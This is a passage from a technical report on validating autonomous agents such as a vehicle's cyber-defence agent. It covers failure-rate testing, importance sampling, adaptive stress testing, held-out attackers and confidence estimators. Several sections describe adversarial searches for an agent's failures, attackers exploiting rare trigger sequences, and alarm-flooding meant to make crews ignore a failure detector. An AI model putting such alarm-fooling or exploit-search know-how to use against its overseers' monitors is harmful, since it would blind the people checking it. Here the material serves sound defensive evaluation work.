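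Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a car is no worse takes

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which is 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough for them. Test driving can therefore settle some safety questions before launch and not others.

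In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued that testing would take too long to measure the reliability of software for aircraft and nuclear control, where the target may be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails about once in $10^{10}$ hours, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for a single failure.

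They also reject extrapolating from a falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment they cite, removing six bugs lowered the chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. Even if that trend continued, and testers could run a system that normally takes one input a minute at 1,000 times normal speed, they would need about 42 years to find the last bug they had to fix to reach one failure in a billion hours. The extrapolation is even less safe for a trained policy, because retraining to remove one failure can introduce others.

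Having several agents vote might also help, as Kott and colleagues suggested for AICA. If three agents each fail independently on one patrol in a thousand, two or more will fail together on about three patrols in a million. But Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot show that failures are independent at such low rates. Agents trained in the same simulator probably share many of their mistakes, and confirming the three-in-a-million rate directly would take about a million failure-free patrols.

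Testing may still be feasible for the vehicle. A crew may accept one serious error in a thousand patrols if the only alternative is a fixed rule or nothing, and a fast simulator can run 2,995 patrols overnight.

### When the agent or the attacker changes

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, that the trials are independent, and that they resemble the patrols the agent will face in service. Butler and Finelli point out that dropping the first assumption makes the problem harder, because testers must then measure a separate failure rate for each stage of a mission.

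An agent that learns in service violates that assumption. If agent B updates its weights after every patrol, 2,995 patrols test 2,995 different policies once each. The same thing happens more slowly to a fleet of cars, because no developer would leave the software unchanged for 12.5 years. The miles would be driven by many versions, and pooling them requires an argument that no update made the car worse.

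A change of opponent weakens the estimate more. Suppose the 2,995 patrols were divided equally among five kinds of attacker. The 599 patrols against each kind can show only that the agent's failure rate against it is below about 0.5%. If the enemy always uses the kind the agent handles worst, the relevant limit is 0.5%, not 0.1%.

An enemy can also look for a weakness and exploit it. If a particular sequence of false alerts makes agent B cut the radio in combat, but arises by chance only once in 10,000 patrols, the agent would probably pass the test. An attacker who discovered the sequence could trigger it on every patrol. Other road users don't study a driverless car for faults to exploit, so a failure rate is more informative for the car than for a cyber-defence agent. The agent's evaluator needs to estimate how often it fails by accident and also search deliberately for anything an attacker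 might exploit.

### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

Ordinary simulation uses most of its computing time on patrols where nothing difficult happens. *Importance sampling* simulates difficult events more often and compensates by giving each failure a smaller weight. If a run $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in service and $q(x)$ in the modified simulator, its weight is $p(x)/q(x)$. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of runs.

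For example, suppose the detector stops working on 1% of patrols and the enemy independently jams communications on 2%. The evaluator suspects that agent B fails mainly when both happen, which is on only 1 patrol in 5,000. The modified simulator makes each event happen half the time. A patrol with both events then has the weight

$$\frac{0.01}{0.5} \times \frac{0.02}{0.5} = 0.0008.$$

If 100 of 1,000 modified patrols fail, and both events occur in all 100, the estimated failure rate in service is $100 \times 0.0008 / 1000 = 0.00008$, or 8 in 100,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 1.4 million patrols to reach the same relative error.

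Suppose one more patrol fails, and on this one the detector stopped but nobody jammed anything. Its weight is $(0.01/0.5) \times (0.98/0.5) = 0.0392$, which is 49 times as large. That run raises the estimate by about half. Evaluators should look at the largest weights as well as the total, because an estimate that depends on one or two runs is unreliable however many runs there were.

The method also requires $q(x)$ to be above zero wherever a failure is possible in service. If the evaluator had switched jamming on for every patrol, that extra failure could not have appeared, and the estimate would have been too low without any sign of the error in the results.

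*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) develops a version of importance sampling in which the modified probabilities depend on the current situation. This suits long runs because jamming may matter a lot during a restoration but hardly at all a minute later.

### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling is most useful when the evaluator already suspects which events cause failures. *Adaptive stress testing* finds such events by training a second agent to make the agent under test fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet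 vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

The procedure goes like this:

1. The simulator starts an encounter between two or three aircraft.
2. At each time step, the search program chooses a *disturbance*, meaning any chance event that affects the outcome, such as sensor noise or the way a pilot responds.
3. The simulator moves forward one step. It returns the probability of the disturbance, whether a near collision has occurred, and how close the aircraft came.
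4. The search program receives the logarithm of that probability as a reward. At the end it gets a bonus if there was a near collision, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if there was not.
5. The program repeats the encounter many times. It spends most of its effort on sequences that have scored well, but also tries ones it has rarely visited.
6. It returns the best sequence, which engineers can replay exactly.

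The reward uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total. On the vehicle, the detector misses 20% of compromised computers. Three misses in a row have a probability of $0.2^3 = 0.008$ and a total reward of $\ln 0.008 \approx -4.8$. A hardware fault that happens once in a thousand patrols has a reward of $-6.9$. If both lead to a lost radio, the search selects the three misses, which the designers should fix first. The penalty for miss distance indicates whether the search is getting closer to a failure before it has found one.

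Lee and colleagues had the collision-avoidance software only as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. They therefore had the search choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, so that a list of seeds reproduces a whole encounter. The same method should work on many network simulators. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot learn that one kind of disturbance tends to cause problems.

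Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was replacing, and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which only the new one failed. They reported their findings to the ACAS X developers while the system was still in development. The same comparison would help with retraining, because an evaluator could search for patrols on which the new agent B fails and the old one succeeds, instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance.

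The method does not measure a failure rate, because the most likely failure may account for only a small part of that rate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* adds that such searches tend to settle on a single failure and miss the others. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent this. Once their search settles on a failure, it lowers the reward at the step where one choice stands out most from the alternatives, so that later attempts look elsewhere. They also search mostly in a cheap simulator and check what they find in an accurate one. They demonstrated this on a chase across a grid of 16 squares, which gives little evidence of how it would work on a neural network.

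### Dense reinforcement learning for driverless cars

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines a trained adversary with importance sampling. The simulated cars around the vehicle under test normally drive as people do in real traffic data. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move with a probability learned by a neural network.

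Training that network is hard because almost nothing in normal traffic leads to a crash. Feng and colleagues train only on the moments when a crash could happen soon. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The remaining data were enough to train cars that raised the crash rate, while ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

In the basic highway test, the vehicle crashed in $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ of the runs in natural traffic and in $3.21 \times 10^{-3}$ of the runs among the trained cars, about 20,000 times as often. Each crash among the trained cars therefore counts, on average, as one twenty-thousandth of a crash. With this weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Measuring the rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in natural traffic and about 91,000 among the trained cars, some 2,100 times fewer.

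They then put a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million runs in natural traffic, or about 100,000 times as many. These ratios cover only test runs, not the computing used to train the other cars. The tests varied the traffic's manoeuvres and the road layouts, but not conditions such as weather.

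Feng and colleagues also tried another way of training the cars. It produced more and more crashes as training went on but underestimated the crash rate, presumably because the cars concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others. They could see the error because they had also simulated more than 200 million runs in natural traffic. An evaluator who uses importance sampling to avoid running that many simulations has no such check, and should at least try the method first on a simplified agent whose failure rate is easy to measure directly.

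The weights also depend on knowing $p(x)$, which for cars comes from recordings of ordinary drivers. For the vehicle's agent, an evaluator could measure how often false alerts or broken connections occur, but nobody has a representative record of what future attackers will do. Importance sampling can therefore give a failure rate for an attacker whose behavior is specified, and the evaluator has to report that specification with the rate.

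Work since 2025 has extended these methods more than it has changed them. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), adaptive stress testing has spread from aircraft to flight management, driverless cars and language models. The review also cautions that neither stress testing nor failure-rate estimation provides performance guarantees, since they may not cover every scenario. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) is partly motivated by dense reinforcement learning and addresses the same shortage of informative data. It uses "risk fields" to provide a safety signal throughout a run, whereas a reward that depended on crashes would rarely provide one. This should speed up learning, but a signal that people design will tend to steer the search towards dangers they already had in mind.

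### Networks and attackers the agent has not met

All of these methods can produce precise answers about the wrong scenarios. The usual mistake is to test an agent on the problem it trained on, changing the random numbers but keeping the same network and attackers.

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters for six defenders they had entered in the second CAGE challenge, where one of the six placed second. They made three new versions of the network. In two, they swapped the identities of some computers but kept the network's structure the same, and in the third they gave the attacker extra routes from ordinary computers to servers. The table shows total rewards for three of the defenders, and scores nearer zero are better.

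| Defender | Original network | Four user computers swapped | Two servers swapped | Extra attack routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 policies that vote | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| One policy, trained on a sequence of settings | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| One policy, trained on a random mix of attackers | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

The best defender on the original network lost about three times as much when computers changed places, and a different defender did best in each of the swapped networks. A simple restoring rule and a defender that did nothing scored within a few percent of their old results, so the new networks were not inherently harder. The swaps therefore work as a metamorphic relation, and all six learned defenders violated it. Each position in their input represented one particular computer, so they had learned about that computer rather than about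 computers of its type. Their decoys, which work only on certain operating systems, also stopped working.

Wolk and colleagues consider the swaps less realistic than the extra routes because defenders usually know some facts about each machine. That is fair for an office network with good records, but a mechanic could cause much the same mismatch on the vehicle by replacing the radio computer with a different model.

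They also tried a new attacker, a weaker version of one used in training. It sometimes wasted its turn on computers it already controlled, and the simple baselines did better against it. But five of the six learned defenders did worse, with losses between 11% and 65% larger. The new attacker would return to computers it had lost, which the old one rarely did, and the defenders had never learned to expect that. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent trained against a strong attacker will cope with a weaker one.

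A useful test set for the vehicle would hold back entire attackers and network layouts. Random variations of known attacks are not a substitute. Kekatos and colleagues say their own generated runs cover changes within seven families of scenario, not attacks from outside them. Ideally, someone other than the developers would write the held-back attackers. Each attacker loses most of its value as a test once the developers have seen the results and retrained. The evaluator should report results for each attacker separately, since an average over ten familiar attackers and one new one can hide a complete failure against the new one.

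### When a search finds nothing

Random testing has a known *power*, the chance of finding a fault that is there. In 2,995 random patrols, a fault that causes a failure on one patrol in a thousand has a 95% chance of appearing, but one that causes a failure on one in 100,000 has only a 3% chance.

No formula gives the probability that a guided search will find a failure if one exists. Feng and colleagues found crashes with their own method, but ordinary reinforcement learning failed to raise the crash rate. Someone who had run only ordinary reinforcement learning might have concluded that the car was very hard to crash.

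An evaluator can measure the search's power by planting faults, as in the earlier test of methods for reading an agent's knowledge. The evaluator runs the same search for the same length of time on copies of agent B with known weaknesses, such as a copy that ignores the navigation computer for a minute after two false alerts. If the search finds 12 of 20 planted faults, its power against faults like these is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%.

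That figure determines how much a clean result is worth. If the evaluator thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of such a fault in agent B, and the search then finds none, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%.$$

With a power of 95% it would fall to about 5%, and with a power of 10% it would barely move, to 47%.

The planted faults need to be about as rare and as complicated as the ones the evaluator fears. A search that always detects a copy of agent B that ignores every alert may still miss a copy that fails only after a particular sequence of five alerts. It helps to plant faults at several levels of difficulty and to have someone else choose them, so that the person who sets up the search doesn't know where to look.

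## Testing an agent's estimate of its own confidence

A failure rate describes an agent's patrols on average. During a patrol, the crew would rather know whether the agent is about to make a mistake, so someone can stop it or take over. A confidence estimator is supposed to provide this warning, and the NATO group asked whether simulation can validate one. A good agent can have a bad estimator, so the estimator needs its own tests.

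### Confidence in what?

When an alert arrives from the radio computer, the agent could attach a number to any of four claims:

- The attacker controls the radio computer.
- Restoring the computer from backup will return it to normal.
- The crew will have every service it needs until the patrol ends.
- The assumptions behind the shield's guarantee hold, for example that a restoration never takes more than five minutes.

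Each claim needs its own test because each depends on a different fact. Evaluators can check the first against the simulator's record of the network settings, the second against the computer's condition after the restoration, the third against the mission outcome, and the fourth partly against a log of how long restorations took. An agent could be excellent at recognising compromised computers and still be wrong about whether restoring them will work, for instance because the malware has also infected the backups.

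An agent can accurately judge its chance of being right at each step and still misjudge its chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a patrol requires ten correct decisions, and the agent reports 95% confidence in each and is right 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right on $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of patrols. If the mistakes always occur together, the figure is 95%, and if no patrol has more than one mistake, it is 50%. The confidence reported at each step is accurate in all three cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a different counterexample, and finds that the errors of real language-model agents are linked from step to step. Testers therefore have to score an agent's estimates of mission success against the outcomes of complete missions.

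### Where the numbers come from

The easiest confidence estimate to obtain is the probability the policy gives to an action. A probability of 0.99 for isolation means only that the policy would choose isolation 99% of the time in that situation. If isolating works 30% of the time and every alternative works 10% of the time, training will push the probability of isolating towards 1, even though isolating usually fails.

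Another method is to train an *ensemble*, a set of networks with different random seeds, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. This can expose networks that rely on different cues, such as changed files and bursts of traffic, because they will disagree when only one cue is present. But, like agents that vote, an ensemble does not protect against errors that all its members share. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three language models predicted whether they would succeed at coding tasks. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those unanimous predictions were correct.

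A *novelty detector* measures how far a situation is from the training data rather than the agent's chance of success. *Conformal prediction* takes a score from any of these methods and sets an alarm threshold with a known rate of false alarms. If the agent is built on a language model, another option is to ask it how likely it is to succeed.

### Scoring an estimator

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines perfect calibration as

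$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c,$$

where $C$ is the reported confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds. The following invented results show how to measure departures from this ideal. The vehicle's agent handles 1,000 simulated episodes, each of which starts with a suspected intrusion. An episode is a success if the agent removes any attacker and harms no clean computer. The estimator outputs one of four values.

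| Confidence | Episodes | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of episodes:

$$0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.06.$$

This average weights underconfidence and overconfidence equally. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) adds a *conservative calibration error*, the largest amount by which confidence exceeds the success rate at any confidence level. This error is 0.10 here, and it would be zero or negative for an estimator that never overstated the agent's chances. The measure suits a system in which a false alarm is safer than a missed alarm.

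An estimator can have a low calibration error and still not help the crew identify which episodes are likely to fail. The agent succeeded in 770 of the 1,000 episodes, so an estimator that always output 0.77 would have zero calibration error but would give every episode the same confidence. Testers measure how well an estimator ranks successes above failures with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. The constant estimator scores 0.5, perfect ranking scores 1, and the estimator in the table scores 0.75.

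The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a lower score is better. A failure at 0.95 adds 0.9025 to the sum, and a success at 0.95 adds 0.0025. The estimator scores 0.150, compared with 0.177 for the constant estimator.

The last measure, the *error rate among accepted cases*, is the closest to what a crew cares about. Suppose the agent acts alone when its confidence is above 0.9 and otherwise asks a person. If it acts alone in 600 episodes and fails in 60 of them, this rate is 10%, compared with 23% if it always acted alone. Testers should also report the share of cases accepted, because an estimator can get a very low error rate by accepting almost no cases.

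### Sixty live trials

The evaluator now collects 60 live trials in which the agent's confidence was 0.95, and 42 of them succeed. The success rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{60}} \approx 0.58 \text{ to } 0.82.$$

The interval excludes both the 95% the agent reported and the 90% it achieved in simulation. In cases where the agent would act alone, the failure rate has risen from 10% to 30%.

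The rule is still worth having only if acting alone loses fewer points on average than asking a person. If the penalty is 10 points for a failed response and 1.5 for asking, the failure rate must be below 15%. Acting alone lost an average of 1 point per case in simulation but 3 in the live trials, twice the penalty for asking. Even the optimistic end of the interval is an 18% failure rate, so the evaluator should withdraw the agent's permission to act alone when its confidence is above 0.9.

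The designers could correct the estimator by relabelling 0.95 as 0.70. *Platt scaling*, a common way to do this, fits a smooth curve that converts reported confidence into observed success rates. The reported confidence would then match the observed success rate, but it would never exceed 0.9, so the agent would ask for help every time. The curve normally leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. For the agent to act alone again, the designers need an estimator that can separate cases like the 42 successes from cases like the 18 failures.

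### Conformal prediction with 99 patrols

Conformal prediction starts from a warning score that tends to rise when things go wrong, such as the amount of disagreement in an ensemble. The version called *split* conformal prediction holds some data back to set the threshold. To limit false alarms to 10% of successful patrols, an evaluator would do the following:

1. Train the agent and the warning score, then freeze both.
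2. Collect 99 successful patrols that played no part in the training.
3. Record the highest warning score on each patrol and sort the 99 values.
4. Calculate $(99 + 1) \times (1 - 0.10) = 90$ and use the 90th smallest value as the threshold.
5. Raise an alarm on any new patrol whose score exceeds the threshold.

A new successful patrol brings the number of scores to 100. If its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, it will exceed the threshold only when it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. This argument works for any warning score and any agent.

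The guarantee applies only to successful patrols, so a warning score that was pure noise would satisfy it while missing 90% of the failures. The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 99 patrols the evaluator might have collected. For any one set, the long-run false-alarm rate will usually be between about 5% and 17%.

The assumption that every rank is equally likely follows from *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the 100 patrols would not change their joint probability. Exchangeability can fail if the 99 patrols come from a simulator. If the real detector is noisier than the simulated one, warning scores on the vehicle will run higher, and the alarm might go off on 30% of successful patrols without anything in the procedure revealing the problem. *Foresight* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, acknowledges that its guarantees also depend on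 calibration data that match the conditions of use.

The evaluator could instead collect the 99 patrols on the vehicle, which would take about a week at 100 minutes each if all of them succeeded. This would account for differences in hardware and crew behaviour, but not for an enemy who changes tactics, because past patrols are not exchangeable with patrols against a new kind of attack.

### A flight controller that reports its uncertainty

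NASA researchers worked on the same problem for an agent that learns in service. *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* (Gupta and Schumann, 2004) describes a confidence tool for an F-15 jet's controller. In this controller, a conventional program calculates how to move the control surfaces. If damage changes how the aircraft flies, a neural network learns during the flight to correct the program's commands. The tool uses the network's weights and training history to calculate an interval around each correction that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

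Gupta and Schumann show three simulated runs. With an undamaged aircraft, the interval widened a little after a command from the pilot and then narrowed. The interval became much wider when a control surface jammed, and was widest in a run where the damage had brought the aircraft close to instability. In a later paper, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues report a similar test in NASA's F-15 simulator. The interval widened after one of the small surfaces in front of the wings failed, then narrowed as the network adapted.

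The intervals moved in the right direction, but neither paper reports how often they contained the true value. A 95% interval should contain it about 95% of the time. A narrow interval after a failure might mean that the network had found the right correction, or that it had converged on a wrong one. Checking the 95% figure would require simulating many failures and counting how many intervals contained the true value. If only 80 out of 100 did, the tool would be overconfident even though its graphs looked sensible.

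### Confidence in the assumptions of a proof

A proof about an agent holds only while its assumptions do, and some of those assumptions can be monitored. In the method of Ruchkin and colleagues, engineers first prove that the system is safe under explicit assumptions. They then build a calibrated monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, and combine the monitors' outputs into one number.

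The simplest way to combine the monitors' probabilities is to multiply them. If the vehicle's shield requires correct information about combat and restorations of at most five minutes, and the monitors give these assumptions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. Multiplying treats the assumptions as independent, but with only two this makes little difference, since the true probability that both hold is between 0.7 and 0.8. With ten assumptions at 0.9 each, the product is 0.35, and the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

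Tests of the method used two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. One was a car that has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill within 110 steps, with 2,002 runs. The other was an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, with 194 runs. One of the vehicle's fins had a 33% chance of getting stuck. For each system, one monitor checked whether the state was in the range that the proof covers, and another checked whether recent measurements fitted the model of how the system moves. The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety.

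| | Car: calibration error | Car: AUC | Underwater vehicle: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped with the car but only slightly with the underwater vehicle, whose state monitor was nearly as good on its own. At its worst level, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on both systems.

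Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. On the underwater vehicle, the product no longer overstated safety at any level, but its calibration error nearly tripled to 0.31 because it now often understated safety. On the car, the worst overstatement hardly changed. A test of caution therefore has to examine the highest confidence levels separately, because estimates can become more cautious on average without becoming more cautious in the cases that matter most.

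A broken assumption does not always lead to an accident. When the assumptions failed, the car still reached the top in time in 18% of runs, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%. These low figures support the method because they show that the assumptions were relevant to safety. If most of these runs had been safe, the monitors would mainly have produced false alarms. However, both "real" systems were simulations, so the experiments do not test whether the method carries over from a simulator to a physical machine.

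### Novelty detection for a cyber-defence agent

Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a novelty detector for a defender in the second CAGE challenge. They recorded the defender's transitions (what it observed, what it did and what it observed next) over 10,000 episodes against each of two attackers. One attacker heads straight for the operational server, and the other takes over each part of the network in turn. The detector looks up the latest transition in this record and flags it if its recorded probability is at or below a threshold.

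The choice of threshold was critical. With a threshold of zero, which flags only transitions that never occurred in training, the detector flagged at least one step in 15 of 1,000 episodes against the slower attacker and in one of 1,000 against the direct one. With a threshold of one in 100,000, it flagged all 1,000 episodes against the slower attacker and 782 against the direct one. An episode has 100 steps, so even if only 5% of steps were rare, more than 99% of episodes would contain one. Testers should therefore count alarms per patrol, since that is how a crew will experience them.

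With the threshold at zero, the researchers had the slower attacker switch to the direct strategy partway through an episode. They report that the detector identified the change at the next step. The defender then restored the affected machine and changed to its policy for the direct attacker, after which it met at most two unfamiliar transitions per episode. When it changed policy without restoring the machine, the network kept entering unfamiliar states. The researchers also repeated the switch after removing everything the defender had learned about the direct attacker. The detector still identified the change, but it flagged far more transitions because the defender had no suitable policy.

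These results are encouraging, but they cover only one held-out attacker in one simulator. The comparison counts unfamiliar transitions, so it does not show whether the network suffered less damage. The detector also learns any faults in the simulator as normal behaviour. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that the simulator for this challenge sometimes failed to show the defender that an attacker had exploited a machine. A detector trained in a simulator with that fault might treat a correct alert on a real network as unfamiliar.

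Familiarity alone does not predict whether an agent will succeed, because unfamiliar situations are often harmless and agents can fail in familiar ones. The vehicle's detector would flag a new radio model even if the agent could handle it perfectly, but would not flag an ordinary attack that the agent usually mishandles. *VLAConf* (2026) presents a confidence estimator for robots that addresses this problem in two steps. It first scores how similar a situation is to successful demonstrations, then uses recorded successes and failures to convert that score into a probability of success.

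### Failure detectors for robots

Some of the most thorough tests of failure detectors involve *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict failure from such a model's internal activity. It then tests the detector on tasks left out of its training, since a general-purpose robot will often receive instructions that nobody has tested.

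In simulation, one version of *SAFE* had an average AUC of 0.81 on new runs of familiar tasks and 0.78 on unfamiliar tasks. Scores based on the model's output probabilities averaged between 0.54 and 0.62 on the unfamiliar tasks, not much better than guessing. Measuring the spread of ten sampled actions did better, at up to 0.71, but the extra sampling made one of the models 2.2 times slower. *SAFE* uses a form of conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes over the course of a run. It calibrates this threshold on familiar tasks, so the formal limit on false alarms does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

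*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method under deliberately changed conditions, such as added clutter, different lighting or reworded instructions. It also added runs with such changes to the training and calibration data. The table shows the results on a real robot arm with two models. The F1 score combines the share of failures that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and each figure for a detector is an average over nine alarm thresholds.

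| Detector | F1 with the π0 model | F1 with the π0-FAST model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The added data improved the detector with both models. But with π0, even the improved detector scored well below an alarm that is always on. The F1 score overstates how good the constant alarm is, because it doesn't count successful runs that are correctly left unflagged and because the robot failed in more than half of the test runs. Still, this baseline shows that the detector was far from dependable, which a comparison with SAFE alone would not have revealed.

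Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained a detector entirely in simulation, then set its threshold using real runs with deliberate changes. This detector outperformed one trained and calibrated only on the small set of real runs. This suggests using simulation to supply the many training examples the vehicle's detector needs, and live trials to set its threshold. The number of live trials limits how low a false-alarm rate the threshold can guarantee. Before the deliberate changes, the researchers had only 14 successful π0 runs for calibration. With 14 runs, the split procedure described above can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 15.

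### Asking a language model how sure it is

Kaddour and colleagues tested three language models on 100 programming tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. In another version, the copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
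| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and reading the finished code did not help them tell successes from failures. If anything, their estimates from before the work began separated the two slightly better, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. For two of the models, estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs as the work went on, but by about the same amount in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

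GPT's results show why calibration and ranking need separate scores. Rescaling its confidence estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01 but left the AUC at 0.58, so the estimates were accurate on average but almost useless for deciding which pieces of code a person should check.

Newer models have replaced all three, but they are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the worst, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, by 38. On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its predictions, but by less than its success rate fell. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested models on 1,140 coding tasks and also found that all of them were overconfident. Overconfidence appeared to decrease across successive Claude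 models, but not across GPT or Llama models.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared a model's assessment of its own run with two alternatives, the probabilities of its outputs and the agreement between repeated runs. It tested five models on four sets of tasks in which an agent calls software tools. Agreement between runs was often the best predictor of success, but no method was reliable for every model and task. The probability of the agent's first action had an AUC between 0.23 and 0.69, depending on the model and task set. At 0.23, failed runs usually had higher confidence than successful ones. Some of these figures are uncertain because the samples were small. A vehicle's agent can't repeat a real response to an attack, so measuring agreement would require running the repeats in an onboard simulator or comparing plans instead.

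Developers can also train a model to estimate its chances of success more accurately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small language model report its confidence at every step of a text-based game about household tasks, then used the Brier score to reward reports that matched the final outcome. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the share of tasks the agent completed.

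Part of what such an estimator learns can be as simple as the fact that long runs tend to fail. In a related experiment with recorded runs, the trained confidence had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output matched or beat it in two of them. Lin and colleagues likewise found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also found that pooling all the steps of a task hid overconfidence that appeared late in long runs.

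Hathidara separated two abilities. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. On the vehicle, the first ability would let the agent warn the crew, before the response began, that a certain kind of attack is difficult for it. Only the second would let it warn them that a response under way is going wrong.

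### Deferring to a person

A confidence estimator helps only if low confidence triggers a response that works better than letting the agent continue. In the worked example, the agent refers 400 of the 1,000 episodes to a person. If it had handled those itself, it would have succeeded in 230 of them, or 57.5%, so referral improves the result only if the person succeeds more often than that. The total rises from 770 successes to 900 with an expert who succeeds 90% of the time, but falls to 700 with a driver who guesses right 40% of the time.

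If the agent had referred 400 episodes at random to the same expert, the expected total would have been 822 successes. The estimator therefore accounts for 78 of the 130 extra successes, and the other 52 come from having an expert handle more of the work.

These figures assume that the person always answers in time. If communications were jammed or the crew were busy, many requests would go unanswered. The evaluator has to choose what the agent does in those cases, such as following the simple rule, and test that fallback too. An attacker might also exploit the referrals by sending strange but harmless traffic that sets off a novelty detector every few minutes until the crew starts to ignore its alerts.

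### A validation protocol

An evaluator could test the vehicle's estimator in seven steps:

1. Write down what the confidence refers to, what will count as a success, the threshold for acting alone, and the costs of a wrong action and of asking. Do this before seeing any results.
2. Use separate data to train the agent, train the estimator, calibrate it and test it. Keep all the records of an attack in the same set, and reserve at least one kind of attacker for the test.
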